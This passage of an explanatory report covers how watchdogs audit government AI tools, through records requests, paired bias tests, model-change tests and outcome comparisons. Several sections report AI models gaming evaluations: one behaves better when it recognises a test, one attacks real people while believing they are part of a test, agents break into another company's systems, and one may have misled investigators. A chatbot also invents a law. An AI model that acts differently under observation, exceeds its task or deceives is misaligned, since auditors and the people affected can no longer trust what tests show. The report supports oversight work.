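Auditors can reduce this risk by asking whether the system is needed and lawful, as the Dutch plaintiffs did when they won their case against SyRI without any error rates. They can also compare it with random checks or no checks. But evidence of bias sometimes leads a government to abandon a model instead of repairing it. Rotterdam looked for a way to build a fair one, found it could not rule out bias, and stopped.

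## Which methods still work on language models and AI agents?

Most of the systems that watchdogs have audited give people scores, and the same details produce the same score each time. Language models produce text, which can change from one run to the next. Outsiders can still analyse outcomes if they can tell which cases the model was used in. Whether document requests work depends on whether the agency kept the right records. Tests on a substitute model are easy to run, but the results are hard to interpret without the instructions the agency gave its own model.

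### Where agencies use language models

The federal AI inventory makes US immigration enforcement unusually well documented. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, ICE has used a language model since May 2025 to summarise tips submitted online and recommend a category for each. Palantir supplies this tool and another, ELITE, which extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants to help officers find people.

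According to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, ELITE is not "high-impact" because it only produces addresses, and officers check them before acting. This decision matters to watchdogs because the White House budget office requires testing, monitoring and an appeal process only for high-impact tools. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government also never published a legally required privacy assessment for ELITE.

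Inventory entries can also appear late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a translation tool for immigration interviews that had been running for a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

Britain's Home Office has two asylum tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, and the other, a search tool, answers caseworkers' questions from policy documents about the applicant's country. According to Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, the search tool was fully rolled out in July 2025 and the summariser in April 2026. However, a minister told parliament on 28 April that the summariser was not yet fully operational, in an answer republished in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026). Neither tool was in the government's register of algorithms when Alsherif and Deen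 wrote in June.

Some American police forces use Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, to turn audio from officers' cameras into draft reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, produced more than 3,000 reports with it between December 2024 and March 2025.

There is less evidence about welfare. A March 2025 email from an official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), obtained by ProPublica, proposed using AI and other automation to speed up disability claims. A small pilot was already deciding 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, and the department wanted to reach 30% and then go further. It is unclear from the email whether the pilot used a language model.

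AI agents are language models that carry out a task in several steps, for example by searching databases or running code. In May 2026, ICE's chief information officer said the agency made little use of them and had no plans to change that, according to FedScoop's *ICE work with AI agents is minimal, CIO says* (2026). The FBI was also hesitant and wanted more transparency from suppliers, but the federal health department had already listed some agents in its inventory.

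ICE may be changing course. In December 2026, Rahman and Gooding's *ICE Eyes Major Nationwide Expansion With Up to 1,500 Analysts* reported that the agency's investigative branch was considering hiring contract analysts, including specialists in agentic AI. That does not prove that ICE has deployed an AI agent.

### What an auditor needs besides the model

Rotterdam's model file contained everything needed to turn a person's details into a score, but a language model's file is only one of several things that determine its output.

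| Part of the system | How it affects the output | Record to request |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before any user input | Sets the task and what the model should include or ignore | Every version of the prompt, with dates |
| Retrieved documents: files that software finds and adds to the input | An outdated or missing file can lead to a wrong answer | List of files and when each changed |
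| Tools, such as a database search | Determine what an agent can read or change | Permissions and a log of every action |
| Model version | A new version may answer the same prompt differently | Name and version, with dates of changes |
| Chance | The same input can produce different answers | Settings and results of repeated tests |
| Edits by staff | Officials may correct the output or add their own errors | First output and final document |

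An agency may not have these records yet. For *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*, Wilkinson (2026) used an FOI request to ask about STELLA, a platform on which ICE staff will build and run language-model tools. ICE provided no accuracy figures and did not name the AI companies involved, saying it was still choosing the models. A requester who gets this answer before a launch has reason to ask again afterwards.

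### The prompts behind the veterans' contracts

The best example of what a prompt can reveal comes from the VA. In March 2025, the software engineer Sahil Lavingia joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk. By his second day he had written a program to find VA contracts that the government could cancel. The program gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, and prompted it to extract details such as the value, then to judge whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that could be canceled. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

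ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts from a source and asked half a dozen experts to examine them. Lavingia had also put a version of the code online.

The prompts accounted for many of the errors. They exempted contracts that directly supported patient care but didn't specify what a hospital needs to provide that care, so the model flagged the VA's internet service. They also required the model to judge whether prices were reasonable without including any prices for comparison. The model flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, even though it could not find any of the requested details. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

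The prompts also showed which mistakes the team had tried to fix. ProPublica found that every clarification added in response to past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged wrongly. Lavingia thought one of these clarifications was probably there because a colleague had found the program not aggressive enough.

A prompt can't show how often a program is wrong, and ProPublica did not report an error rate for the whole list. The list's effect on cancellations is also unclear, because Lavingia and the VA both said that staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all and was reviewing about 76,000. If it had chosen those 600 without looking at the list, about 16 would have been on the list by chance.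 Two dozen is not far above 16, but the true number may be higher, since the VA had not shared the details even with members of Congress.

The Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt for its asylum summariser, according to Alsherif and Deen. A single line in that prompt could affect every case. If the line instructed the model to list inconsistencies first, for example, caseworkers would start each case by reading reasons to doubt the applicant.

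### Officials' chat logs

Officials' chatbot prompts can also be public records. In January 2025, someone asked DSIT, Britain's technology department, for the full ChatGPT history of its minister, Peter Kyle. The department refused because separating his official chats from his personal ones in the exported data would cost more than the £600 limit. It suggested requesting only a plain-text copy of the prompts and answers from his official role, and released that copy a month after receiving the narrower request.

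Kyle's seven questions were harmless, including which podcasts to appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and how to explain antimatter. The release is mainly useful as a precedent and as an example of how to word a request. However, the narrower wording produced only plain text, without the metadata in the full export, which an auditor might need to date an answer or link it to a model version.

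Washington State defines public records broadly. JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide* cites a 2015 court ruling that automatic logs of internet use were public records, and argues that a prompt someone deliberately typed should count too. Requests there can be short. In *ChatGPT chat history (Kent Police Department)*, Terse asked for the department's policies on ChatGPT and all sessions since March 2023 that were on city devices or related to work.

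For *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, Sanford (2025) requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities and received thousands of pages. Bellingham and Everett gave the fullest responses. When an Everett police officer asked ChatGPT for a social media policy, it cited a state law that does not exist. Given 29 public comments on the city's development plan, ChatGPT reported significant concern about rapid growth, but the employee who checked the comments found them generally supportive of more housing.

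Sanford compared the logs with the documents the cities sent out. About half the sentences in a letter from Bellingham's mayor fully or partly matched ChatGPT's text. Everett's plan contained long passages from ChatGPT but no apparent factual errors, so staff seem to have caught its mistakes. Sanford needed both records, because the plan did not show that ChatGPT had helped write it, and the logs alone would have made the plan look less reliable than it was. A later story from the same records, about an employee who allegedly used ChatGPT to favour one vendor, led to an investigation in Bellingham, according to Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed*.

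The cities released no chats by elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT and Claude for work without logging in, so her chats had not been saved. Any count of uses based on released chat logs is therefore a minimum.

Logs from a tool built for caseworkers may be more complete. Norris told parliament that the Home Office logs every question to its asylum tools and can audit them. With applicants' details removed, those questions could show whether caseworkers look for grounds to refuse more often than for grounds to accept.

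### Police reports without a first draft

Draft One, a tool for writing police reports, shows how much an auditor loses when a system does not keep its output. A variant of ChatGPT drafts the report from the recorded speech, without using the video, and leaves gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that it is accurate and copies it into the police records system. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

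EFF (2025) studied Axon's manuals and records from police forces that use Draft One. An Axon product manager had told police that the company did not store the original draft "by design", because it didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Without the draft, nobody can measure how often the software mishears someone or how much officers correct, or tell whether a false statement came from the software or the officer. The software could also describe the same recording differently on a second attempt, and no record would show it.

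Axon's logs show when an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but a police force can't export a list of all the reports written with Draft One. Outsiders depend on a disclosure in the report text to find them. Palm Beach requires one at the end of each report, so staff could search for "Draft One". The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such requirement and told EFF that they could not produce a list. Axon tracked which reports used the software, and it exported the data for a Colorado police force struggling to answer a journalist's request.

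Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish between a system people can understand and one they can audit. An opaque model can still be auditable if good records exist of what it did. By that standard, the main obstacle to auditing Draft One is that it doesn't keep the first draft, a design choice that a law can reverse. According to EFF, California now requires police to keep the first draft, and Utah requires a disclaimer on reports written with AI. Only California's rule would let an auditor compare the draft with both the recording and the final report.

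### Testing the same model with a different prompt

Amnesty International could not afford the matching software behind Telangana's welfare system, but many language models cost a few dollars to test. Anyone who knows that an agency uses GPT-4o can send made-up files to the same model for as long as OpenAI offers it.

Such tests have found bias in summaries. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) took the case notes of 617 people receiving social care from a London council, made copies with the gender changed, and compared 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more directly and tended to play down women's needs, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference. Whether a council's summaries have this bias could therefore depend on its model, and an auditor who doesn't know which model the council uses can't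 tell whether the finding applies.

Even if the tester uses the same model as the agency, the result applies only to the tester's prompt. The agency's prompt might tell the model to ignore names, or might ask for something that makes bias worse. The VA's program depended so heavily on its instructions that asking the same model a neutral question about each contract would not have tested the program.

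A tester who can't see the agency's prompt can partly get around this by trying a dozen plausible ones. If the model treats two groups differently under all of them, it probably does so under the agency's prompt too. If the difference appears under only a few, the tester has a specific reason to demand the agency's prompt. The documents a system retrieves are sometimes easier to obtain. For example, the Home Office publishes its country policy notes, so a tester could rebuild part of its asylum search tool.

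### One run is not enough

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026), a team led by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, they averaged 86%.

The 86% shows how far a single try can overstate reliability, but it is not an estimate for a government summariser. The researchers built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

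If a model makes a certain mistake in 5% of runs, a single run will probably miss it, while 59 runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Even after 100 runs without an error, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

Repetition also changes the paired test. Suppose a tester writes two versions of a benefit claim that differ only in the claimant's name, one typical of locals and the other of migrants. The tester gives each version to a model 200 times and asks whether the claim needs a fraud check. The model recommends a check in 24 runs (12%) with the local name and 40 runs (20%) with the migrant name. If the name made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in only about 3% of such tests.

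That is good evidence about one claim, but the name might matter less in another. To estimate the average gap across many claims, the tester needs to consider both kinds of variation:

standard error = √(B / F + W / (F × R))

F is the number of different files, and R is the number of runs for each file under each name. W is the variance due to chance in a single pair of runs. Here it is 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.80, or about 0.27. B is the variance of the true gap across files. If the gap typically varies by 10 percentage points from file to file, B is 0.01. The margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error.

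| Files | Runs per file under each name | Total runs | Margin of error for the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 | ±21 points |
| 50 | 4 | 400 | ±8 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2,000 | ±4 points |

Spreading 400 runs across 50 files gives a far better estimate than running one file 400 times. The tester should also use several names for each group, because a single name can suggest an age or social class as well as an origin.

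For summaries, which give no yes-or-no answer to count, the tester can list the facts in each file that matter to the decision, then count how many each summary includes. The person counting should not see the names.

### Has the vendor changed the model?

A chatbot's answers can change because the vendor has replaced the underlying model, even if the agency has changed nothing. To check a public chatbot, a tester can ask a fixed set of questions several times each, save the answers, and repeat the exercise later. The tester then measures how different the two sets of answers are, pools them, and splits the pool at random thousands of times, measuring the difference each time. If random splits rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, something has changed.

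Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. With an average of ten answers per question, it typically detected an altered model about 77% of the time. They tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released versions. The 11 were not necessarily worse, since a provider may, for example, have compressed the model to save money.

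Auditors can mistake a change in behaviour for a loss of ability if their test questions all have the same right answer. In the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2% in three months, but they had tested it only on primes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that the model had not been good at the task before and had gone from almost always answering yes to almost always answering no.

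A changed answer could also come from a new system prompt or new documents. The tester can narrow down the cause by putting the same questions directly to the vendor's model. If the model's answers have stayed the same but the agency chatbot's have changed, the agency probably altered its prompt or documents, or switched models. When only caseworkers can use a tool, outsiders have to rely on version records and the vendor's notices to its customers.

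### Why outcomes are still useful

An auditor who compares outcomes doesn't need to know the prompt or the model. For the asylum summariser, the auditor would compare decisions made with and without a summary, for each nationality. This requires a record of which cases had a summary. Palm Beach had this kind of marker for its police reports, but Lafayette did not.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) made a small comparison of this kind, between 334 cases in which caseworkers had the summariser and 95 in which they did not. The tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes when they reviewed a transcript, and checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without it. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly, but there were too few cases to test every group.

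There were arguably too few cases to test any group well. If about half of applicants are granted asylum, a comparison of 334 cases with 95 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 16 percentage points. For a single nationality, it would have to be larger.

Specialists in the pilot also read every summary before a caseworker saw it and rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The finding on quality therefore covers only summaries that a specialist had approved, and a live service without that check could do worse. Alsherif and Deen, who criticize the pilot, cite the 23% of caseworkers who were not fully confident in the summaries, but this is weak evidence because it represents only six of the 26 survey respondents.

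None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions. They are not well placed to judge, because someone who reads only a summary can't notice what it leaves out. According to Alsherif and Deen, caseworkers do not have to check the output against the original. A legal opinion reported by EIN warns that the tools may filter out crucial information.

Such an effect could be serious for individuals but hard to see in the totals. Suppose 5% of summaries leave out an important fact, caseworkers miss half of these omissions, and 40% of the missed omissions turn a grant into a refusal. The grant rate would fall by one percentage point. Detecting a fall from 50% to 49% would take about 39,000 decisions with the tool and as many without it, by the formula for paired tests with separate groups. In the time it took to collect that many decisions, new laws or a war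 could easily change the grant rate by more than one point.

Direct comparison is more promising for individual cases. A lawyer who obtained the summary through a subject access request could check it against the interview transcript and list what was missing. A few dozen such files would not give a reliable error rate for all applicants, but one omitted account of torture would show that the safeguard had failed in that case.

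Agencies can also choose a flattering measure of success. According to FedScoop, an ICE official said that Palantir's "targeting system" had an 80% success rate, compared with 30% for its predecessor. He meant that officers take somebody away in handcuffs from 80% of the locations the system identifies. The figure does not show whether the person taken away was the one they were looking for, or what happened to people at the other locations.

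### Auditing an agent's actions

A correct final message is not enough to show that an agent did a task properly, because the agent may have searched the wrong person's records or changed a file along the way. Small error rates also add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time.

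An auditor therefore needs a log of each action, including the database searched, the terms used and any record altered. Some of this information may be in another organisation's files. If an agent searched a licence-plate network for an officer, for example, the network's log might record the search under the officer's name. Requesters should ask whether the log distinguishes an agent's searches from the officer's own.

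Substitute testing is harder for an agent than for a summariser because the tester has to build imitation databases and tools for the agent to use. These imitations may leave out whatever causes problems in the real system, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested.

### When watchdogs use AI themselves

A language model can read thousands of pages of chat logs or contracts in hours, where a reporter would need months. The Australian project that tracks agencies' AI statements already uses one to summarise changes. GIJN's *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files*, a webinar for investigative journalists, covers large leaks in the age of AI and uses the VA contracts as an example.

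That case is also a warning to journalists, who might use a model to extract the value of each contract from a pile of documents. The VA's program got more than a thousand of these values wrong. It used old models and gave them only the first pages, both of which a newsroom can avoid. Comparing the results with the correct values in a public database would also have exposed the errors.

When there is no database to check against, reporters can estimate the error rate from samples. Suppose a model searches 20,000 documents and marks 500 as relevant. Reporters read all 500 and find that 450 are relevant, a precision of 90%. They then read 400 of the other 19,500 at random and find two relevant documents that the model missed. At that rate, the model missed about 98 relevant documents and found about 82% of all the relevant ones.

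The second figure is much less certain than the first. Two misses in a sample of 400 are consistent with about 12 to 350 missed documents overall, so the model may have found anywhere from 56% to 97% of the relevant ones. Reporters can publish the 450 documents they have read and confirmed. They can't claim that there are no others, and they can compare how often two agencies did something only if the model misses documents from both at about the same rate.

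## What if a system behaves differently under test?

An audit can mislead if the agency or its supplier stages the results, for example by using a different model to answer the auditor than the one it uses on claimants. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently, even if nobody at the agency wants it to. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

### Staged results

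An agency can mislead an auditor with genuine records. Suppose a model flags 10% of group A and 20% of group B, and the auditor asks for 500 files from each group. A random sample would contain about 50 flagged people from group A and 100 from group B. If the agency instead picks files so that each group includes 50 flagged people, the model will appear to flag both groups at the same rate. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites several technical studies of how the audited party can manipulate evidence. The reporters in Amsterdam had to trust the city not to do this, because the city ran their tests itself.

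To keep an agency from hand-picking the data, the auditor or a statistics office can draw the sample. Published totals also help, because if the agency's annual figures show a gap between two groups' selection rates, a sample with no gap looks odd.

Auditors can detect a substituted model by comparing its scores with those in real people's files. If a claimant's file records a risk score of 0.83 and the disclosed model gives 0.41 for the same details, either the agency has handed over a different version or the auditor has the inputs wrong. A few dozen such mismatches would be hard to dismiss as input errors.

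A simple welfare classifier can't detect when it is being tested. Nothing in the inputs to Rotterdam's model showed whether a person existed, so a real claimant and an invented one with the same details got the same score. An agency could still stage the result of an audit by adding code that detects the auditor's records and lowers their scores.

A language model processes all the text in a file, including details irrelevant to the claim. It has also learned from enormous amounts of writing, some of it about how people test AI. An invented case file with round numbers, no spelling mistakes and a stereotyped name may resemble a test more than a real claim.

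### How often models recognise tests

Models could already distinguish many tests from real use in 2025. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) studied Meta's Llama 3.3 with probes, small programs that look for a pattern in the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. The probes could separate test prompts from real-use prompts. They also correctly classified current safety tests as tests, which suggests that those tests already look artificial to the model.

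A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. For the model's predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. An auditor who searches the output for phrases such as "this seems to be a test" would therefore miss most cases.

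In December 2026, AISI published newer results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

That figure comes from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model will misbehave and often involve unusual situations, so it can't be applied to a housing benefit claim. A model may also consider that it is being tested without concluding that it is. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. If a model suspected a test in 96% of tests and also in 90% of ordinary conversations, it would have little basis for treating the two differently.

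AI systems sometimes mistake real situations for tests, which can be dangerous. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. A model that handles government files could make the same mistake and treat a real applicant as part of a test.

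### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that detects signs of a test makes an audit misleading only if it also changes its behaviour in a way that affects what the auditor is measuring. A summariser could identify every invented asylum interview and still summarise each one as it would a real one.

Models can differ in how much they change their behaviour under test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which two Claude models were given a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The figures come from a single task, and peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.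 Still, an auditor who tested Fable 5.2 on that task in an obviously artificial setting would have found only about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without the line.

Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2 are harder to interpret. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that the company examined the model's internals during automated behavioural tests and, in 43% of the transcripts, found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic did not report the size of the effect or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

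None of these experiments involved a government tool, and there may be less to gain from "behaving well" in a summary than in a test of cheating. A model that detected a bias test might treat two names more equally, but auditors can't assume it would. An auditor with access to the model can check by running the same files with and without a line that announces a test. If the gap between the two groups shrinks with the line, the results of any recognisable test are probably too favourable.

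A failure is informative even if the system recognised the test, though a pass is then less so. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In their experiments, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. If a model discriminates in a test it has recognised, an auditor has little reason to trust it to stop with real applicants.

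### How much access does an auditor need?

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much an auditor gains from access to the model's internals, from data (the number of queries the auditor can make), and from computing power.

The researchers start with an audit task for which they already know the right answer. They train a probe to do the auditor's job with a fixed amount of each resource, then record how well it does on new cases. They repeat this for every combination of amounts and draw a curve through the combinations that work equally well. The curve shows how much of one resource can replace another. If a probe with many queries and little access does as well as one with few queries and full access, an auditor who is refused full access can ask for more queries.

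The access levels follow the structure of a neural network, which passes its input through a series of layers. At the lowest level, the probe gets only the final answer. Next it gets the raw score behind the answer, or the probabilities of the words in a reply, and then the hidden layers between input and output, starting with those nearest the output. "Computing power" here means the size of the probe.

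| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap in selection rates between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect answers that the developer had swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access to internals |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one hidden layer |

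The researchers trained the 1,650 classifiers to have group disparities of different sizes. A larger probe reduced the average error in the estimated disparity by 2 to 10 percentage points, and for all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the disparity is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the auditor can estimate it from those answers.

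A hundred queries is still very few. If an auditor simply counts the flags among 50 people from each group, and about 20% of each group are flagged, the margin of error for the difference between the two rates is around 16 percentage points. With 1,000 people from each group, it is about 3.5 points.

In the manipulated-answers task, the developer sometimes ran a different input through the model and reported the result as the answer to the auditor's query. The researchers chose a replacement input that reversed the answer but was otherwise as similar as possible to the original. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

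With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over all sizes and numbers of queries, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. These gains bring the average AUROC to roughly 0.69, so the typical probe was far from reliable even with full access. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

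The task also leaves out an easier way to cheat. An agency could show the auditor a different model, whose internals would match its answers. Only a comparison with the agency's actual decisions would reveal the substitution. The probes failed at the lowest access level, but they had no such decisions to compare with, so a watchdog that has claimants' letters should expect to do better.

The four language models were Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. To study lies, the researchers used an existing collection of transcripts in which a user asked whether a statement was true and the system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

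Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data could not fully make up for missing access. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to hidden layers scored 0.90, while one trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Scores also differed between models. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral.

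These detectors worked much worse on other kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on new types, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. More training data often made this worse. The detectors may partly have learned to spot the effects of an instruction to lie, which would not help catch a model that misleads people without being told to.

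Two of the three tasks used tiny networks with five inputs and artificial data, so the results for disparities and swapped answers may not hold for language models. They also don't carry over directly to existing welfare models such as Rotterdam's, which consisted of decision trees and so had no hidden layers. The ranking of the resources is probably more reliable than the exact figures, especially for group disparities, where simple statistics lead to the same conclusion.

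### The case against black-box audits

Two years earlier, Casper, Ezell and colleagues had argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to much more than inputs and outputs. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so a black-box auditor can easily miss a rare failure. The auditor also can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of any filters around it. And a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

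Casper and colleagues want auditors to have "white-box" access, which would let them examine everything inside the model and retrain it. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data, details of how people use the system, and the developer's own test results. Companies have resisted this. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

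Goyal and colleagues' results support Casper and colleagues on manipulation but not on measuring disparities, where access to internals hardly helped. Casper and colleagues would reply that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still have biased reasoning. Biased reasoning matters most when the auditor's test cases differ from those the system will handle later.

A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues somewhat supports the argument for access. The researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged auditors to find it. As Goyal and colleagues describe it, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not. With so few teams, skill or luck could have played a part, and the training data may have helped more than the weights. Another study that Goyal and colleagues cite found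 that lie detectors with access to a model's internals were only slightly better than those without.

Watchdogs that audit governments often have some of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, such as a manual or a contract, but not even black-box access. An agency that bought a language model from a company may be unable to provide the model's internals. Models such as Llama are an exception, because anyone can download and examine them.

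### Real cases are harder to stage

An auditor who compares the outcomes of real cases largely avoids both problems, because the system handled those cases without any signal that an auditor would look at them later. The agency could still alter the records, but claimants, their lawyers and the courts hold copies of many decisions. If an agency had changed one record in ten, comparing 29 randomly chosen records with the claimants' own letters would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one change. Records from before the auditor's first request are the safest, because after that the agency may start handling cases more carefully.

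The drawback is that real cases rarely differ in just one respect. Paired tests solve that problem, but they require invented applicants, which a language model may detect. As a compromise, auditors can change one fact in real files, used with the person's consent and with identifying details removed. The study of care summaries did something similar by swapping the gender in real case notes.

Auditors can also check how artificial their files look. They could mix 50 invented files with 50 real ones and ask the model to sort them. A model that guessed would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a score that high suggests the invented files need more work. A low score doesn't prove that the files look real, because the model's answers may not reflect everything it can detect.

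### Evaluators inside the company

The people who get the deepest access to AI models usually get it by agreement with the company. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That summer, OpenAI let in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and a researcher from another organisation to investigate.

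According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three investigators spent six days on the premises and addressed seven specific questions. Their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved.

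The investigators still had far better access than any outside group could have obtained. They got about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. On the first return visit, they clarified how OpenAI had assembled the datasets and ran more experiments. For the second, they received a much larger set of transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. It stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

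The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. It depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges in a footnote that these considerations affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. An outside watchdog that expects no cooperation doesn't have such a relationship to protect.

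Since September 2026, several AI companies have promised to accept embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the idea.

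The main dispute is over how independent such evaluators can be. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures, demands that evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. The companies also choose their evaluators.

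In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the evaluators are independent at all, because many of their organisations share staff and funders with one another and with the industry. Those ties don't show that anyone has changed a finding, but METR's footnote shows how a good relationship can influence a report without instruction from the company.

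Even an ideal evaluator embedded at an AI company would cover only part of a government AI system. Someone inside OpenAI could examine whether GPT-4o behaves differently when its input looks like a test, which no asylum charity can do. But that evaluator would not see the Home Office's prompt, the interview transcripts or the decisions caseworkers make after reading a summary. A charity with its clients' files can see some of those decisions and publish what it finds without the company's permission.
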